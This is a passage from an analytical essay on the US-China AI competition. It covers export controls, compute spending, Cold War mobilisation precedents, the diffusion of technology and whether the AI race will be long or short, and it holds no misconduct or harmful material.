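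Removing the controls would not close the gap, because Chinese companies also spend less. The $70 billion forecast for Chinese internet companies is about a tenth of what the four American companies expected to spend. As a crude estimate, if both groups could buy the same chips at the same prices, the gap in new compute might be 10 to 1 instead of 25 to 1. It could be smaller, since Chinese companies might spend more if they could get better chips.

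The Chinese system is not necessarily to blame for the lower spending. Bequelin points out that China has smaller capital markets and poorer consumers, with a GDP per person about a sixth of America's. A democracy at the same income level would probably be behind too. Guo and Xu blame the system more, because they think the Party's control of resources keeps household incomes low.

Some of the shortage is also Beijing's own choice. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese buyers had to use the chips inside the country, while Beijing wanted companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad. A company could not have used the chips without breaking one of these rules. Nvidia told investors that it was effectively shut out of the Chinese data-centre market. Beijing has accepted slower AI progress now in the hope of no longer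 needing American suppliers later.

Export controls are also a form of state direction. Officials tell American companies which customers they may not supply, which resembles the quotas of degree 4, although the aim is to slow a rival rather than to build anything at home. The American lead in compute therefore depends partly on compulsion. This supports the case for state direction at one point in the supply chain, but not for a state-run laboratory, since private companies designed the chips that the controls cover.

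The controls might also strengthen Huawei in the long run by giving it customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks these customers could help Huawei improve its software by finding faults as they train larger models. Beijing had wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, and set up the chip fund in 2014. After 2022, private Chinese companies gained a strong commercial reason to cooperate.

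### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the difference in compute would suggest. In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The best Chinese models were still some months behind at the end of 2026. *US vs China*, citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, reports a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the two countries' top models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The earlier and later figures may come from different kinds of test, so the gap may have narrowed less than they suggest.

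If the compute used in training runs grows fourfold a year, a country with a fifth of the compute should be about 14 months behind (ln 5 / ln 4 = 1.16 years). With a fourteenth, it should be almost two years behind. Chinese laboratories have therefore made up at least half of their expected lag in other ways. Their engineers have become good at saving compute, and they can learn from published research. OpenAI and Anthropic also accuse Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models.

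Some of these methods work only for a follower, because a laboratory can't copy the answers of a model that nobody has built yet. Chinese companies may therefore not be able to lead with the compute they have, even though they lag by only a few months. Still, the short lag shows that an American lead is difficult to extend while the leading models are on sale, whoever runs the laboratories.

Scholars draw different conclusions about the Chinese system from this record. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) argues that the Party kept firm political control but let private companies, universities and foreign contacts flourish enough to produce new technology. Guo and Xu reply that an autocracy can produce isolated successes but not the long series of innovations that an industrial revolution needs. Xu is one of the economists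 who used the soft budget constraint to explain why centralised economies innovate badly in new fields.

A hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's early work, whereas a state programme launched Sputnik. Guo and Xu nonetheless compare the two, treating DeepSeek as a success that a regime can achieve by mobilising massive resources. DeepSeek fits the Chatham House account better. Guo and Xu's argument about customers is stronger. When they wrote, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, while the leading Chinese models each had between 10 and 150 million monthly users and were often free or very cheap. With so little revenue, Chinese developers would find it hard to pay for much larger models even if they could buy all the chips they wanted.

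## Sustaining a long contest

A country can tax heavily, put off repairs and accept shortages for three or four years because people expect these burdens to end. The Cold War lasted more than forty years. It was also a system competition, a rivalry that tests each side's political and economic order. The AI contest could last as long, and its outcome could depend on how widely each country uses AI as well as on who builds the best model. In that case, a country would need a level of state direction that it could sustain for decades.

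### How the United States avoided a garrison state

In 1941 the political scientist Harold Lasswell warned that permanent danger could produce "garrison states", run by specialists in violence. Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) examines why the United States did not become one after 1945. It covers five ways the federal government turned the country's resources into military power: raising money, raising soldiers, and steering resources into weapons production, military research and the industries that supported defence. In each, a more demanding option had serious support between 1945 and about 1961 but was not adopted.

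NSC-68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950, was written by officials who thought military spending might rise to about 20 percent of national output. Spending rose from 5 percent in 1950 to 13 percent in 1953, during the Korean War, and then gradually fell. Congress approved little more than half of the $10 billion in extra taxes that President Truman requested in 1951, and it never put into effect his plan for a year of military training for every young man. Some planners hoped to move factories away from cities that Soviet bombers might attack, but the government relied mainly on advice and tax relief to persuade the owners.

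Friedberg gives two main reasons for these outcomes. Congress and the president had to agree, so opponents of any strong new power had several chances to block it. Many leaders, including some at the very top, also sincerely believed that the state should stay limited. He argues that this resistance preserved the economy's vitality and the voters' support, which made it easier for the United States to sustain the contest for forty years. But he notes that some of the resisters were southern Democrats defending segregation and others were isolationists. He thinks the consequences could have been catastrophic if the most determined of them had won.

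The political scientist Stephen Krasner's simpler explanation is that nuclear weapons gave the United States a formidable military without a strong state. Friedberg replies that influential people proposed several other strategies for the nuclear age, all of which needed a far stronger state, and that the Soviet Union had the same weapons and mobilised much more. So nuclear weapons didn't dictate the American choice, but they did make it possible, because without them the United States might have needed a huge army in Europe whatever its voters wanted.

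It is also unclear how much restraint helped the economy. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence* (Harrison, 2003) reports that studies of market economies have found only a weak link between defence spending and growth. If the money comes out of consumption instead of investment, people are poorer than they would have been, but the economy can grow just as fast. The political benefit is easier to see. From 1948 to 1989, each extra percentage point of American output that went to the military came almost entirely out of private spending. Households and companies felt every increase, and a larger one would have needed more of their consent.

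AI development in 2026 needs less of this consent because private investors pay for most of it. It depends instead on their willingness to keep investing, which could end sooner than a tax would.

### How heavy was the Soviet burden?

Estimates of Soviet military spending in 1980 differ enormously. The table uses the figures that Harrison collected.

| Source | Share of Soviet GNP, 1980 |
| --- | --- |
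| Soviet budget as published at the time | 2.8% |
| Soviet budget as revised in 1989 | 7.9% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 7.9% |
| Dmitri Steinberg, independent scholar | 13.1% |
| CIA | 15.2% |
| William Lee, former CIA employee | 15.0–17.1% |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | 15.5–17.3% |

The United States spent about 5 percent that year. The published Soviet budget understated military spending because officials had moved the cost of weapons and military research into civilian accounts. The CIA instead counted missiles, aircraft and troops and multiplied them by estimated prices. This method was not very reliable. In the 1970s the agency more than doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending for 1970 after a much higher Soviet number reached the West. Even the CIA's *Rubles* (1985), a set of papers for the White House, contains two estimates, 14 percent in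 one paper and "about one-sixth" in another.

Harrison also examined a photocopied report, apparently by a Soviet commission, that put spending in 1980 at 165.6 billion roubles, which would be about 27 percent of GNP. Many of its figures are suspiciously tidy, such as a maintenance budget of exactly 40 percent of the total. Harrison gave the document 21 out of 40 for authenticity, so it is weak evidence for a burden above 17 percent.

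By 1985 the CIA put military spending at 14 percent of output in the Soviet Union and 7 percent in the United States. Much of this difference came from the smaller size of the Soviet economy, not from how either country was governed. The agency estimated that Soviet forces in 1983 would have cost $235 billion at American prices, 15 percent more than the United States spent, and that the Soviet economy was about 55 percent as large as the American one. Any government with an economy that size would have needed to spend 7 × 1.15 / 0.55, or 14.6 percent, of its output to support the same forces.

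China's economy is about two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, and larger than America's after adjusting for price differences. Matching American spending on AI would therefore strain China much less than the arms race strained the Soviet Union.

### Why the Soviet economy collapsed

The arms race probably did less damage to the Soviet economy than many people believe. In *The Soviet Economic Decline*, Easterly and Fischer (1995) found only some evidence that defence had "modestly contributed" to the decline. They found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education. They attributed this mainly to diminishing returns, since each new machine added less than the one before and Soviet industry was unusually bad at replacing workers with machines. The claim about replacing workers is now doubtful, because the economist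 Brendan Beare later found statistical mistakes behind it, according to the blog Nintil.

Slow growth doesn't explain a sudden collapse anyway. Harrison (2002), in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, notes that Soviet output per person rose fivefold between 1928 and 1987 and was still growing, but then real incomes fell by a third in four years. The timing also counts against the arms race as the cause, because Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, had scaled down his military aims before the economy began to shrink in 1990.

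Harrison's own explanation is a loss of fear. In a command economy, managers and workers work hard because they expect to be rewarded if they do and punished if they don't. Both take resources, so the regime relies on its reputation for carrying out its threats. He argues that this reputation had been weakening and that the strikes of 1989 destroyed it.

Others put more weight on Gorbachev's decisions. An article from the Hoover Institution dates the end of the command system to September 1988, when he disbanded the Communist Party departments that supervised each branch of industry. These accounts are compatible because a leader who dismantles the means of enforcement also makes his threats less believable.

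The Soviet collapse is therefore poor evidence that heavy mobilisation destroys an autocracy. Friedberg's argument requires only the weaker claim that restraint helped the United States last, but his comparison with the Soviet Union supports even that claim less than it first appears. An American government would be taking a large gamble if it expected an AI race to make China's economy collapse.

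### Emergency powers after the emergency

A democracy that mobilises for a long contest may also have trouble demobilising afterwards. The economist Robert Higgs's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* describes a "ratchet effect". In an emergency the government gains new powers, and opportunists inside and outside it attach their own plans to the cause. Afterwards the government gives up only some of these powers, so it enters the next emergency with more power than it had before the last one.

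The US income tax shows how wartime measures can outlast a war. About four million Americans owed federal income tax in 1939, and more than 40 million did in 1945. In 1943 the government began making employers deduct the tax from wages, which made it much easier to collect. The deductions continued after the war, and most workers went on paying.

Sweden is the usual counterexample. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Econlib (2014), notes that it stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet built one of the largest governments in the developed world. The Second World War did affect Sweden, which rearmed and rationed goods despite its neutrality. But most of the growth in its taxes came after 1960, in peacetime, which suggests that voters can want a large state without a crisis.

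The powers most relevant to AI have a mixed record of ending when the emergency does. The War Production Board closed within months of victory, but the parts of the Defense Production Act that Congress kept in 1953 have lasted seven decades beyond the Korean War. The government's long monopoly on nuclear fuel is a worrying precedent for anyone who wants a state AI project to be temporary, because officials can always argue that the technology is still too dangerous to give up control.

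### Ding's theory of diffusion

If a contest lasts for decades, the country that invents a technology may not be the one that gains most from it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding develops this idea in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), focusing on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which have many uses and keep improving. These technologies raise productivity slowly because companies have to reorganise their work around them. American factories got half their mechanical power from electric motors only around 1920, almost forty years after Edison opened his first power station.

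Ding thinks the advantage from a new technology goes to the country that spreads it furthest, which requires many ordinary engineers who can adapt it, as well as a few brilliant inventors. In Ding's account, the advantage comes later and from a wider range of industries than in the older theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating a few new industries and taking the profits before others catch up.

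One of Ding's cases is how the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy before the First World War. The older theory would have predicted that Germany would do so, because it led in much of science and made nearly nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes. Ding credits machine tools, which American companies used to make interchangeable parts for guns, then sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and professional societies set common standards that helped methods spread between industries.

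This is a persuasive account of why dominance in chemicals wasn't enough for Germany. It is harder to show that diffusion made the United States rich, because the country also had a huge domestic market, abundant raw materials and millions of immigrants. Ding studies only a few such cases, one for each industrial revolution.

Under Ding's theory, the state would have plenty to do in a long AI contest, but mostly at degree 1. It could pay for technical training, support common standards and help universities work with companies.

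### Does China spread technology well?

The Wire China reports that Ding thinks the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* mentions a 2023 paper in which he found China's capacity for diffusion much weaker than people assume. When he divided the indicators in a global innovation ranking into two groups, China's average position was about 14th for the ability to innovate but 47th for the ability to spread innovations. He also counted 159 universities in the United States and 29 in China with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference.

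Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, cite Ding's book but reach the opposite conclusion about China. They think China may be years ahead in deployment because the state coordinates deployment there. They write that China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction, and that DeepSeek's models have reached 260 hospitals. They also cite a survey in which 72 percent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States.

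Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Klaassen and McDonald describe a Tsinghua University "hospital" where AI doctors treat thousands of patients a day with 93 percent accuracy, but its original patients were simulated, and the accuracy figure comes from exam questions. Robots and automated ports are real achievements, but many use little of the general-purpose AI that this race is about. Trust is also hard to compare between countries when people in one have good reason to be careful about criticising official policy.

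*How America Can Get the Edge in AI*, an opinion article in The American Mind, argues more generally that autocracy has an advantage in AI, because AI works best with centralised data, clear objectives and monitored behaviour, all of which suit China's government. That is plausible for surveillance, but most companies want AI for jobs such as writing software or answering customers, where a central authority has no special advantage.

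Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, offers a way to reconcile the two views of China. He argues that central direction suits a country that is catching up, because officials can see what leading countries have done and concentrate resources on copying it. At the frontier, nobody knows what will work, so a country needs many people trying different things.

Japan is one of his main examples. Its carmakers worked closely with their suppliers, and by 1980 Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones. About two-thirds of Japanese research spending went into improving production processes. When computing shifted towards software and the internet, the same close relationships kept newcomers out. France and Italy had similar trouble once they ran out of American methods to copy.

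Frey still sees a role for government. In his account, American competition law forced IBM to sell its software separately from its computers and broke up AT&T before the commercial internet took off. He thinks concentration in a few large technology companies now threatens AI in the United States, much as Party control does in China.

Frey's theory fits much of China's record, since the state has helped most with known targets such as solar panels, while private companies produced the leading AI models. But he also thinks that experimentation in the provinces has withered, which is hard to reconcile with their competition over AI. China also now leads in some industries where it used to follow, such as batteries. Frey could credit private firms for this, but the shift makes it difficult to tell in advance when an industry will move from catching up to leading.

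Apollo is another case that doesn't fit the theory well, unless "frontier" means that nobody knows which design will succeed, whether or not anyone has done the job before.

Frey's evidence about AI itself is out of date. He noted in 2025 that language models had grown 10,000-fold in five years but still scored about 5 percent on ARC, a reasoning test, and took this as a sign that scale alone would not be enough. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. New training methods contributed as well as scale, so Frey may still be right that progress needs new ideas, but a few very large companies have been able to supply them.

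### How many companies use AI?

No survey asks American and Chinese companies the same question on the same terms every year. The available figures measure different things:

| Figure | Share using AI | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Census Bureau, late 2026 | 25% | American businesses of all sizes |
| Klaassen and McDonald, January 2026 | 40% | Firms in the US and Europe with AI in their workflows |
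| China's industry ministry, early 2026 | Over 30% | Larger Chinese manufacturers |
| SAS survey, 2024 | US 65%, China 83% | Managers who said their organisation used generative AI |

Fortune reported the Census Bureau figure in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), along with a share above 60 percent for computing and publishing firms. The bureau counts a small shop and a large bank as one business each, which lowers the overall share because small firms use AI less. The Chinese ministry counts only larger manufacturers, so its figure could be higher than the American one even if Chinese companies as a whole used AI less.

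The software company SAS asked managers in the United States and China the same questions, and which country led depended on how adoption was defined. China was well ahead in the share of organisations using generative AI at all, but 24 percent of the American organisations said they had fully implemented it, compared with 19 percent of the Chinese ones. The survey covered only 1,600 managers worldwide and is now two years old.

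Even in the United States, most use is light. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. The evidence doesn't show a clear leader. Klaassen and McDonald give a figure for Western companies but none for Chinese ones, so their claim that China is years ahead rests on examples.

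### Can a state order companies to use AI?

China is trying to spread AI through its economy and society. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" policy, which covers science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The policy's targets are for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, and for China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035.

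AI Plus works mostly through subsidies, pilot projects and official encouragement. It doesn't require private companies to use AI, so for them it is at degrees 1 and 2. Beijing has more direct power over state-owned companies and public services, and for state firms the policy can come close to an order. The agency that supervises the largest state companies began its own AI campaign in 2024.

Governments can order AI installed more easily than they can make it useful. There is no clear way to measure the 70 percent target, so local officials have an incentive to count whatever is easiest. When officials pursued patents this way, Frey writes, companies filed large numbers of low-value ones, and unneeded AI agents would be even easier to produce.

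The United States had a similar experience with electronic health records. Under a 2009 law, the government paid hospitals and doctors more than $35 billion to adopt them and later cut payments to those that did not. The share of general hospitals with at least a basic system rose from 9 percent in 2008 to 84 percent in 2015. Money and rules had spread the technology very quickly, but many of the systems couldn't exchange data, and doctors complained that they spent more time typing. The law had rewarded hospitals for having the software and using it in specified ways, which was easier to check than whether patients were better off.

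States can still help where one organisation's use of a technology depends on everyone else's. A hospital gains little from digital records if no other hospital can read them, so it is worth the state imposing a common standard. Most business uses of AI don't have this problem. A law firm can use AI to search documents whatever its competitors do, and will probably know better than a ministry whether the tool is worth paying for.

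### What if the race is short?

All these lessons assume a long contest, and Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks it may be short. He argues that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, millions of copies could make ten years of progress in one year or less. A country that reached this point a few months early could build a huge advantage before its rival got there, and it would hardly matter which country had trained more engineers or had more sustainable taxes.

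The value of a short lead depends on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose AI does part of the work instantly, while the rest takes people as long as before. If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. Chinese models have lagged by seven months on average, and the table shows how long the progress a leader would make in that time would have taken at the old pace.

| Share of research work done by AI | Speed of research | Progress in seven months |
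| --- | --- | --- |
| 26% | 1.35 times | 9.5 months |
| 50% | 2 times | 14 months |
| 90% | 10 times | 70 months |

The figure in the first row comes from a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, in which Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. At that level, a seven-month lead is still worth less than a year. But the share had been under 1 percent in February. If it keeps growing at a similar rate, the last row could describe the leading laboratories within a few years or sooner.

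The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and other measures differ greatly from it. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. Using that figure in the table would exaggerate the effect, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for results and interpret them.

METR, an evaluator independent of the AI companies, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. In early 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of about seven months. By November 2026, public models could complete tasks of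 up to 27 hours. Progress has therefore sped up, as the short-race argument predicts, though growing investment could explain some of this without AI improving itself.

Limited computing power may restrict how much AI systems can speed up AI research. These systems can think of experiments much faster than a laboratory can run them, and large training runs take months. Automating research would also make chips more valuable, since a laboratory with more of them could run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. The American lead in computing power would then matter more, and so would the export controls that help maintain it.

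A short race may not favour mobilisation, because reorganising the laboratories could disrupt their work for long enough to use up most of the lead. To avoid this, a government would have to mobilise well before the decisive period, when it was still unsure whether mobilisation was necessary, or leave the laboratories working where they are and concentrate on guarding them.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the race to advance AI research is fast and the race to put AI to use is slow. Models can complete some software tasks that would take a person more than three working days, yet only about one in six American employees uses AI daily. Ding's and Friedberg's lessons still apply to the race to put AI to use. They would lose most of their relevance if the leading country could turn its research lead into military power before its rival caught up, but doing so would still require factories,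 weapons and soldiers trained to use them.
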